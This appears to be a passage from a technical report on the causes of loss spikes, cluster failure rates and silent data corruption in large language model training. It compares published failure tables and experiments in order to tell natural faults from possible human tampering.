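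The loss can also spike under plain gradient descent if the curvature varies from place to place. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, gives an example with two parameters and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. From a steep starting point and with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle in a flatter place, where the curvature is 2.01, below the threshold of 2.11. The review lists as an open problem whether spikes in large runs come from this mechanism or another.

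### Rounding errors and delayed failures

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* distinguishes the trigger of a spike from the instability that makes a spike possible. The researchers trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at unusually high learning rates to cause spikes. They also used QK-Norm, the change that ended Marin's spikes, to remove one known source of instability. This let them study the output layer, which scores every possible next token.

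Some of the spikes were fast and temporary, with very specific triggers. The model's worst prediction during one spike came when it had to complete the word "Commandery" after seeing "Command", and its loss on that token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. When the researchers skipped each batch that caused a spike and restored an earlier optimizer state, new spikes soon followed. But adding adjustable scaling factors to the normalization layers greatly reduced the spikes across five pairs of runs with matching seeds.

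Other failures, which the researchers call time-bomb spikes, came late and were permanent. Adam slowly shifts the average score that the output layer produces. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But training usually uses BF16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. For example, scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27 and 73 percent, but after a shift of −1,025, both round to −1,024 and the probabilities become equal.

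To test whether rounding mattered, the researchers trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the output layer. FP32 is a 32-bit format that is more precise than BF16. "Mixed" means the layer calculates in BF16 but stores its parameters in FP32. The table shows how many of five seeds failed at each peak learning rate.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
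|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 mixed | not reported | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 storage and calculation | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

This is strong evidence that rounding causes the late failures in these models, but weaker evidence about large runs. A learning rate of 0.1 is about 700 times the peak rate of the largest K2-Horizon model, and although small models tolerate higher rates, the researchers warn that their results may not transfer. At 0.03, two of the five runs failed even though they differed only in their random seed, so comparing just two runs can be misleading.

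Rounding in the attention layers can also disrupt training. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces one well-known failure to rounding errors that are biased in one direction, so they build up in the parameters instead of canceling. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, describe a 450-million-parameter model that trained normally for 25 billion tokens. Then its gradient norm grew a thousandfold and its loss drifted upward, with no error message.

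To find the cause, they froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recalculated the backward pass of two of its 24 attention layers in FP32. The forward pass stayed bit-for-bit identical, yet the gradient norm fell to less than a hundredth of its previous value, so almost all of the excess gradient was numerical error. A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that the gradients are right. After a partial repair stopped the blow-up, some gradients were still wrong by more than their own size, and the loss stayed 0.01 to 0.02 above that of an accurate run.

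### Spikes that don't recover

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports that loss spikes in MIST, a family of models trained on written descriptions of molecules, never recovered by themselves, unlike the harmless ones in *BioMatrix*. The loss jumped to a higher level, and the model failed to converge even if training continued.

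The team tested possible causes one at a time. The spikes appeared on several supercomputers with three types of chip, with different shuffles of the data, and with different ways of splitting molecules into tokens. Switching to FP32 made no difference. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but left the model with a higher final loss, and models with fewer than ten layers didn't spike at all. In the team's tests, lowering $\beta_2$ and moving the normalization ahead of each layer's main calculation were both effective fixes. MIST's optimizer, LAMB, averages squared gradients as Adam does, so the effect of lowering $\beta_2$ supports the Adam account.

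The FP32 result is the opposite of the one in the output-layer experiments. Both can be right if there is more than one kind of spike. In that case, a laboratory can't rule out a natural cause because one known mechanism doesn't fit. The repetition across supercomputers rules out causes specific to one site, including tampering with its machines, but not tampering with code or data that the sites share.

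### Using these results in an investigation

Each replay changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, so together they narrow down the cause.

| Replay | If the spike returns | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, same batches | Something persistent is at work: state, data, code, settings or a bad chip | Suspect a momentary fault or small numerical differences |
| Earlier checkpoint, same batches | Suspect the data, code or settings | The later state contributed |
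| Same checkpoint, different batches | The model is unstable without those batches | Those batches probably acted as the trigger |
| Same checkpoint and batches, different machines | The original machines aren't needed to explain it | Suspect the original machines |
| Same checkpoint and batches, higher precision | Rounding in the recalculated part is an unlikely cause | Suspect rounding |

The one K2 attempt that got through shows that a single replay can mislead, so each test needs several repeats. Replays also work best if the software can reproduce a run exactly. Otherwise, a spike may vanish because of tiny differences unrelated to the change being tested.

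To check the Adam account, a laboratory needs the size of the gradient and of $v_t$ for each layer at every step. Totals for the whole model can hide the pattern, because Molybog and colleagues saw gradients rise in the early layers and fall in the others just before a spike. For the output layer, the useful quantities are the average score and the difference between BF16 and FP32 results. A laboratory that didn't record all of this can still measure it by rerunning those steps, if it has a checkpoint from before the spike and the exact order of the data, and if the spike returns.

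Some spikes will remain unexplained after all these tests. The cause could be a momentary chip fault, a change nobody logged, a natural mechanism nobody has described yet, or interference. How suspicious such a spike is depends on what share of past spikes the laboratory has explained. Another unexplained spike means little if its engineers normally can't explain half of them, but a cluster of new unexplained spikes deserves a security investigation if they have explained 98 of the last 100. None of the teams above reports the share of spikes it explained in a large run.

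Even an explained spike could have been caused deliberately, because people choose the settings, code and data on which these mechanisms depend. Such a spike could look natural in every measurement, so a laboratory also has to check whether the run used the settings, code and data it had approved. A mismatch still wouldn't prove intent. Marin's engineers accidentally turned off their own cap on large updates, and a log of the settings would have looked the same if one of them had done it deliberately.

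## Failure counts from large computing clusters

Many training runs stop because a machine fails or a program crashes, even though the loss looks fine. A few companies and universities have published counts of these failures across entire clusters. The counts are the best public baseline for hardware and software failures, but the operators counted different things, and they knew the causes less often than their tables suggest.

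### Interruptions at Meta

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about nine a day, or one every two and a half hours. The job still achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time, because automatic recovery was quick. Meta sorted 678 unexpected interruptions by cause:

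| Cause | Share | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 22.9% | 155 |
| PCIe device | 18.0% | 122 |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | 9.0% | 61 |
| Faulty GPU compute | 7.4% | 50 |
| Software bug | 7.1% | 48 |
| Host maintenance | 6.2% | 42 |
| Kernel fault | 5.8% | 39 |
| System reboot | 5.6% | 38 |
| Numerical errors, silent data corruption | 5.5% | 37 |
| Network switch or cable | 5.3% | 36 |
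| Solid-state drive (SSD) | 4.4% | 30 |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 1.2% | 8 |
| Unknown | 1.0% | 7 |
| Server's main memory | 0.3% | 2 |
| Cooling | 0.3% | 2 |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 0.2% | 1 |

PCIe connects a server's processor to devices such as GPUs and drives. NCCL is Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, and its watchdog ends a job when a communication step takes too long.

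Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. The table rows that clearly name hardware add up to only 65 percent, so the 78 percent must also include rows where the cause is less clear, perhaps host maintenance and system reboots.

Meta labeled only 1.0 percent of the 678 interruptions "unknown", but the labels on 145 of them, about a fifth, don't identify a cause, so an attacker may have more room to hide than the 1.0 percent suggests. These 145 are the watchdog timeouts, kernel faults, reboots and official unknowns. A watchdog timeout is a symptom, and Meta itself put such timeouts in the category "Unknown" in an earlier table. Salpekar and colleagues think the kernel faults may have come from hardware, software bugs or particular workloads, and rebooting the server usually cleared them.

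Meta has a tool for finding the server responsible for a hang. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Knowing which server failed is enough to get the job running again, but it doesn't show why the server failed. Even a correct hardware label doesn't rule out interference. Many of the PCIe failures came from a bug in the drives' firmware (their built-in software) that made the drives refuse to write data. Deliberately altered firmware could have produced the same entries.

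### One symptom, several causes

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger count of about 55,400 incidents in 778,135 language-model training jobs of all sizes over three months. The researchers sorted the incidents by symptom.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failures | 39,687 | 71.7% | CUDA errors, overloaded processors, lack of memory |
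| Implicit failures | 6,096 | 11.0% | hangs, slowdowns, invalid numbers |
| Manual restarts | 9,582 | 17.3% | changes to code or data |

Explicit failures come with an error message or exit code that points to the fault. Engineers typically noticed them within about a minute and found the source in 2 to 15 minutes. CUDA errors, which come from Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, alone made up 36.1 percent of all incidents.

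Implicit failures are harder to diagnose because they produce no error message. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a GPU became defective during training and all the machines got stuck at almost the same moment. After ten minutes, a timeout ended the job. Several standard tests failed to reproduce the problem, which came back only after engineers had trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on several machines for more than six hours. ByteDance has since deployed a tool that traces communication between GPUs in more detail, and in 60 percent of cases it finds the faulty GPU within 20 seconds.

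For jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues also traced one month of incidents with three symptoms back to their causes:

| Symptom | Incidents | Caused by user code | Caused by infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal memory access | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Job hang | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Invalid number (NaN) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An illegal memory access happens when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. Broken memory can cause this, but so can code that mishandles text sequences of different lengths. Hardware caused only one in three of these failures. The four NaN cases include both kinds of cause, but they are too few to estimate how often each occurs. The user-code column covers programming and configuration errors, and would probably also have included a bug that an engineer introduced deliberately.

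Failure counts can differ greatly depending on whether a table classifies failures by symptom or by cause. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from a company that makes software for running AI clusters, reprints a failure table from Minder, another ByteDance system. GPU memory errors account for 38.9 percent of failures in that table, compared with 0.3 percent in Wan and colleagues' table. The two systems covered different sets of jobs, but part of the gap probably arises because bad memory can first show up as a CUDA error. A laboratory that compared its own memory failures with the wrong table could wrongly conclude that it had a hundred times too many.

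Manual restarts complicate the record further. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of infrastructure problems and partly because engineers kept changing the training method. That is about 22 restarts per 1,000 servers per day, roughly ten times Meta's interruption rate. Many of the restarts were intentional, so the difference doesn't mean that ByteDance's machines are ten times less reliable.

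When a job fails right after a code change, engineers can't easily tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure. ByteDance adds to this problem by holding back some code updates until a failure forces a restart. This avoids an extra stop, but it means that repairs and code changes happen together. If the engineers can't quickly find the bad machine, the system removes a whole group of suspect machines and continues. These are sensible ways to keep thousands of GPUs busy, but they leave less evidence about what went wrong. If an insider added a harmful change to one of the delayed updates, colleagues might well blame the hardware.

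### From 16,000 to 100,000 GPUs

To compare jobs of different sizes, we can convert each count to a rate per 1,000 servers per day. If a job on $N$ servers has $K$ interruptions in $D$ days, the rate is

$$r=\frac{1000\,K}{N\,D}$$

The best-known count comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 GPUs. In 54 days, the job had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones. With eight GPUs per server, that gives

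$$r=\frac{1000\times 419}{2048\times 54}\approx 3.8$$

The later job on 32,000 GPUs had a lower rate, at 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes. That is 80 failures a day on 12,500 servers, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day.

Suppose a laboratory has only the record from 32,000 GPUs and builds a cluster with 100,000. It would expect about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. If failures were independent, a day with more than 50 would be very rare. But the laboratory would see about 80 every day, and it could not explain from the old record why the rate per server had nearly tripled without an attacker.

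It isn't clear how much of this increase is real. Salpekar and colleagues describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place, production data in another and an assumption in a third. They ran one short experiment on 98,000 GPUs, but they caused a failure on purpose to test the recovery system, so the experiment doesn't show how often failures occur naturally. An older Meta cluster had a rate of 6.5, and applying that to 12,500 servers also gives one failure every 18 minutes. This may be a coincidence, or the figure for 100,000 GPUs may be based on the failure rate of older machines.

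Other projections for clusters of this size vary a lot, and those based on component lifetimes assumed for illustration are a poor baseline. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that assumes each network link lasts five years on average. At 100,000 GPUs, links alone would then stop the job in less than half an hour, which is equivalent to about 4.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, switches and cables caused only about 0.12 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Some watchdog timeouts may also have been network faults, but counting all of them would only raise the figure to 0.33.

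There is better evidence on how failures scale within one cluster. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 GPUs in total. They modeled the average time between failures as

$$T=\frac{1}{N\,r_f}$$

where $r_f$ is the number of failures per server per day. In other words, a job on twice as many servers should fail twice as often. This matched jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs well. For 16,384 GPUs, they projected 1.8 hours between failures. Llama 3, which ran on newer chips in a different cluster, averaged 3.1 hours. Proportional scaling seems to work inside a cluster, but the rate itself doesn't carry over to another one.

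Some problems also appear only at full scale. When Lablup and its partners started a job on 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. Together, the 60 servers sent so many small read requests that they overwhelmed the storage system. After the engineers reorganized the files and changed the storage settings, loading took less than eight minutes. An ordinary fault that a small test couldn't have revealed had caused the kind of delay an attacker would want.

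### The same design, two failure rates

The two clusters in Kokolis and colleagues' study had the same design and type of GPU. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the other had 2.34. Staff also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the first cluster, and the researchers suspect that its workloads put more strain on the chips. The failure rates differ by a factor of 2.8, as do Meta's figures for 100,000 and 32,000 GPUs, so an increase of that size can occur without any change in scale.

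The 30-day average failure rate in the first cluster also varied, from about 2.5 to about 17.5 within a year. (The paper gives these figures as failures per server per day, but they fit its averages only if they are per 1,000 servers per day.) A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, until an update fixed it. In the summer of 2024, a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up again.

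Better monitoring can raise the count as well. Meta usually added a health check after someone reported a kind of failure that the existing checks missed. The measured failure rate then tended to rise, because the new check caught problems that had probably been there all along. A laboratory that improves its monitoring because it fears sabotage may therefore see more failures almost immediately, and could mistake the increase for confirmation of sabotage.

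### What counts as one failure

Lablup's report covers a much smaller cluster, with 504 GPUs of Nvidia's B200 type in 63 servers, 60 of which trained a single large model. Over roughly the same 55 days, it gives four different failure counts:

| Unit | Count | Rate per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Periods when the cluster was down | 14 | 4.2 |
| Failure events | 17 | 5.2 |
| Failures of individual servers | 21 | 6.4 |
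| Training runs that ended abnormally | 23 | 7.0 |

The rates assume 60 servers running for 55 days. The counts differ because two servers can fail during one downtime, and because the abnormal endings include runs that operators stopped. All the counts are correct, but the highest is 64 percent above the lowest. Two laboratories with identical machines could report such different rates just because one counts servers and the other counts downtimes.

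Lablup could not identify the cause of 4 of the 21 server failures (19 percent). That is far more than the 1.0 percent of interruptions that Meta lists as "unknown", but close to the one-fifth that have no real explanation.

Another 4 of the 21 were slowdowns, in which a server kept working but held up the others. Such failures can waste a lot of computing time without stopping a job, so counts of interruptions miss most of them. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59 percent of training jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, and these jobs took about 35 percent longer on average. Lablup also cites Lin and colleagues, who found that slow workers affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU time. They mostly blamed uneven division of the work, not faulty hardware. Healthy machines also vary in speed, and Llama 3's training speed changed by 1 to 2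 percent over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat. A saboteur who wanted to waste a few percent of a laboratory's computing time would probably do better to slow the machines than to crash them.

### A few bad machines

Failures tend to recur on the same machines. Kokolis and colleagues call servers that repeatedly cause failures "lemon nodes" and found 40 of them in the two clusters. In the larger cluster, these servers made up 1.2 percent of the machines but affected 13 percent of daily jobs. Removing them reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 percent to 4 percent. More than 85 percent of the suspected lemon nodes then failed a hardware or configuration test, most often because of a GPU or memory module. The rest passed, so either they were not defective or the tests missed the defect.

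Lablup reports a similar concentration, with three of its 63 servers accounting for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs. This overstates how unevenly defects occur, because operators often kept a server out as a precaution. The GPU error codes are stronger evidence, since two servers produced 5 of the 10 failures with a recorded code. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines.

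Repeated failures on one server are therefore normal and aren't good evidence of tampering. They can also hide tampering, since an attacker with access to only a few machines could make those machines behave like lemons. A few lemons can make failures bunch together without any attack, as the faulty switch did in the first section's example.

### How the leading causes change

The two Meta training jobs show how quickly a baseline can go out of date. Each cause's rate in the table below is its share multiplied by the overall interruption rate. For the later job, this assumes that the cause table and the rate of 2.3 cover the same period. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists faulty GPUs at 30.1 percent, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 percent, so the table below uses 35.3.

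| Cause | Llama 3: share | Llama 3: rate per 1,000 servers per day | Later job: share | Later job: rate per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35.3% | 1.34 | 7.4% | 0.17 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 17.2% | 0.65 | 22.9% | 0.53 |
| Software bug | 12.9% | 0.49 | 7.1% | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 8.4% | 0.32 | 5.3% | 0.12 |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | 1.7% | 0.06 | 9.0% | 0.21 |
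| SSD | 0.7% | 0.03 | 4.4% | 0.10 |
| PCIe device | no such row | no such row | 18.0% | 0.41 |

Memory replaced faulty GPUs as the leading cause of failures even though its failure rate per server fell by about a fifth. The rate for faulty GPUs fell much further, to about an eighth of its earlier level, because Meta fixed specific faults and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. A laboratory that tracked only each cause's share of failures would have seen memory's share rise while memory failures were becoming rarer.

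PCIe failures did increase, from negligible in the previous version of the job to the second most common cause, partly because of the firmware bug. If Meta had used the Llama 3 table as its baseline, this sudden wave of failures across many servers would have looked very suspicious. Both tables list the same type of memory, HBM3, so the GPUs were probably of the same generation, which suggests that a baseline can become outdated even without new chips.

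The causes and rates of failure also change with new chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compares two generations of Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the newer H100, in a system at the University of Illinois. Job failures came mainly from hardware errors outside the memory on the A100s and from memory errors on the H100s. Each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. Much of that difference is due to memory size, since an H100 in this system had 96 gigabytes and an A100 only 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was 24 percent shorter on the H100s.

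The rate of errors in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, changed even more. The 106 A100 servers had 1,922 NVLink errors in 895 days. At that rate, the 152 H100 servers should have had about 450 in the 146 days of the study, but they had none. Cui and colleagues attribute the hardware's improvement to better drivers and a more tightly integrated design. An engineer who used the A100 rate as the baseline for the H100 servers might have suspected that someone had switched off the error log.

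Error patterns can differ between clusters even when the chips are the same type. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) compares 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers and finds that the machines share some error patterns but differ in others.

In Lablup's B200 cluster, a generation after the H100, NVLink errors were back as the most common specific type, with 5 of the 17 failure events. An engineer who had worked only with the Illinois H100s might have found those five errors alarming. But 17 events are too few to establish that NVLink is the B200's main weakness. A small laboratory that replaces its chips may need many months to learn which failures are normal.

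## Experiments with faulty chips and injected errors

A defective chip can return a wrong result, such as 1 + 1 = 3, without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). SDC resembles covert interference more closely than a crash does, because training continues and the usual logs can look normal. Researchers have studied it by training models on machines known to be defective and by deliberately corrupting calculations on working ones.

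### How one wrong number spreads

The damage from a wrong bit depends on its place in the number. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, seven for the digits, and eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude. If bit $j$ of the exponent (counting from zero) flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of

$$2^{2^j}$$

A flip in the lowest exponent bit doubles the number, while a flip in exponent bit 6 multiplies it by about 18 billion billion. A flip in the last fraction bit changes it by less than 1 percent.

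When the chips average their gradients, they dilute an error in one chip's gradient but also spread it to every machine. With $N$ chips, an error of size $\delta$ shifts the average by $\delta/N$. On 1,000 chips, an error of 10 million still shifts it by 10,000. Because every copy of the model receives the same wrong update, comparing the copies afterward won't reveal the fault.

Gradient clipping reduces the effect of most large errors, but it can fail badly on the largest. When the gradient norm $\lVert G\rVert$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, clipping multiplies every gradient by $\tau/\lVert G\rVert$. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026) point out that if one chip's error makes the norm infinite, this factor becomes zero. The work from every chip is then lost for that step, and the optimizer updates the parameters using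 only its stored averages. An error can also produce an invalid number (NaN). In a 2025 engineering post, Meta describes how a NaN spreads from one chip through later calculations until the whole cluster stops.

### How often it happens

Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 and attributed six of them to SDC. Google estimated that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Both figures leave out any corruption that nobody noticed.

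ByteDance has since searched for the unnoticed cases. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks selected calculations during training and confirms suspicious ones when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

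| Count | Events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions from SDC | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta's later job, interruptions from numerical errors or SDC | 37 | about 1.5 million |
| ByteDance, all detected incidents | 18 | 1.9 million |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 12 million |

The figure for Meta's later job again assumes that its interruption rate and its table of causes cover the same period. Meta traced those 37 interruptions to seven servers, or one bad server per 8 million GPU-hours. ByteDance found one bad GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours. Per GPU-hour, Meta therefore had more events than ByteDance but fewer bad machines. A laboratory that installs a detector like ByteDance's could also see its count rise sixfold without a change in its hardware.

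Defects often appear long after installation. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases, and 40 percent emerged after about a year of use. A machine that has worked well for months can therefore start miscalculating through an ordinary defect.

### Finding the bad machine

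Meta's engineers took between several hours and several days to trace each numerical failure. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion, all in a single expert in one layer, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers traced the damaged parameters to a server using diagnostic tools and a map of which server held which part of the model.

The number 32 may have an ordinary explanation, though such a neat block of damage might look deliberate. Nvidia GPUs run calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads, called warps. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-center GPU and found error patterns that line up with these groups. Salpekar and colleagues don't say whether a fault of this kind caused the damage at Meta.

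Meta also built a test that compares servers by running the same short training job on each, with the same data. To make the job exactly repeatable, the engineers turned off some speed optimizations and automatic algorithm selection. After a fixed number of steps, all healthy servers should have identical checkpoints, so any server whose checkpoint differs is suspect.

A single test of this kind can easily miss a defect. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, ten runs would all miss the fault 82 percent of the time, and a laboratory would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching it. The fault also appeared only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges, so a test with inputs outside those ranges might never trigger it. The vendor's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight defective machines.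 All eight had passed such screening before they entered service, so this sample overrepresents faults that the tests miss.

Ordinary monitoring doesn't help much either. Zheng and colleagues found no link between these faults and memory-error counts, temperatures or clock speeds. Watching the loss and the gradient norm caught only a quarter of the confirmed defective GPUs. ByteDance's engineers now replay the exact job that went wrong and compare the results on different machines.

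### Training on defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software fixed the order of every calculation, and all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the defective hardware.

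They first looked at individual calculations in the model's attention and feed-forward blocks. After each block, they compared the two machines' results and overwrote the wrong values with the right ones, so errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. On ten of those, the error rate was below 2 in 10,000 values for every type of calculation. On the worst machine, nearly 3 percent of the attention outputs were wrong. The errors often came in bursts separated by long stretches without any. A few were enormous, and at one machine's worst moment the wrong values were off by a factor of trillions on average.

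Next, the researchers let errors build up over one training step before they copied the healthy machine's parameters across. They measured the largest error in the gradient relative to its true size:

$$\max_t\frac{\lVert g'_t-g_t\rVert}{\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

Here $g'_t$ is the gradient on the defective machine at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the correct gradient. The result was 5.1 percent on the worst machine and below 2 percent on 12 of the 15. Individual values can still be wrong by a factor of trillions, because a value that is trillions of times too large can still be small if the correct value was almost zero.

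Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate during pretraining. The defective machines' loss curves were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, yet the models' parameters drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift quickly. Most models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. They think the errors only push the model onto a different path, after which normal training carries it further away. If so, a large difference in parameters is a poor measure of how much corruption there was.

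The researchers also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine. On one task, CosmosQA, nearly all of them disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2 percent of questions, less than the 6.7 percent of answers that changed when the training data was shuffled differently. But one machine's loss spiked near the end of training, and its final model got every question wrong. The same machine produced normal models on two other tasks, so the outcome depended on the task as well as on the defect.

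Each model in this study trained entirely on one defective machine, so the effects should be stronger than in a cluster where most machines are healthy. But the measurements probably prevented some errors, because frequent comparisons left the chips less busy. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers checked it after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step.

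Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) varied the stability of training in a follow-up with 12 defective machines, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*. The table shows four of their settings. They counted a result as clearly worse if the final loss was more than 0.5 percent above the healthy machine's.

| Start | Learning rate | $\beta_2$ | Healthy loss | Worst defective machine | Clearly worse |
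|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | diverged | 5 |
| From scratch | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |
| Healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.607 | +0.05% | 0 |

The same defects did almost no harm in stable training but serious harm in unstable training. A $\beta_2$ of 0.999 is also the setting at which Bai and colleagues saw Adam produce spikes on its own. A spike can therefore have two ordinary causes at once, a fragile optimizer and a bad chip, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

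Model size also affected whether errors appeared. One machine made no errors with the standard model, but training a wider model on it ended in NaNs, and skipping the affected steps didn't save the run. A server that passes a small test job can therefore still fail on the full-size job.

### Injecting errors on purpose

Researchers can't choose where a defective chip goes wrong, so some have corrupted calculations on healthy chips instead. Altenbernd and colleagues wrote a tool that flips bits in the inputs to a matrix multiplication and then restores the original values. In a model with 60 million parameters, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Errors in the backward pass did much more damage than errors in the forward pass, because they go directly into the gradients.

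The model's loss also depended on how often errors were injected. After 1,000 steps, it was 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step out of ten, and 4.33 with errors in one out of a hundred. With errors in one step out of a thousand, it was 4.30, the same as without injected errors.

The same researchers built a detector that watches how much the optimizer changes the parameters. It raises an alarm when

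$$\Delta R_t>\frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

$R_t$ is the typical size of the update in whichever group of parameters changes most, and $\Delta R_t$ is how much that size differs from the previous step's. $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient norm, $\mu$ is the average $\Delta R_t$ early in training, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. After an alarm, the software repeats the step. The researchers tested this over 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps:

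| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The detector slowed training by about 1 percent and raised no false alarms in the runs without faults. Each fault it prevented would have set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. But the researchers switched the faults off while the software repeated a step, and a real defective chip might make the error again. They also injected faults much more often than real ones occur.

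*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that gave more attention to persistent faults. The researchers simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and collected more than 6,000 resulting error patterns. They then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended within 1 percent of the normal perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Runs without injected errors also varied by up to 1 percent. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats.

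| Format | Unchanged | Finished with changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, smaller exponent than BF16) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never produced a damaged model. A laboratory that cares about hidden damage may therefore prefer a format whose runs crash more often.

The loss curves took four forms. In some runs the loss spiked and recovered, and in others it spiked and then got steadily worse. In a third group it settled at a higher level without any spike or NaN. In the last, it stayed close to normal while the parameters drifted. Some models whose perplexity looked normal still scored lower on separate language tests. The standard safeguard, which skips a step when the loss is NaN, kept many runs from crashing, but it can't catch errors that produce plausible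 numbers.

Errors in the final weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. Errors in forward-pass outputs or in the gradients passed between layers did more harm because they affected more calculations on the faulty GPU before the averaging.

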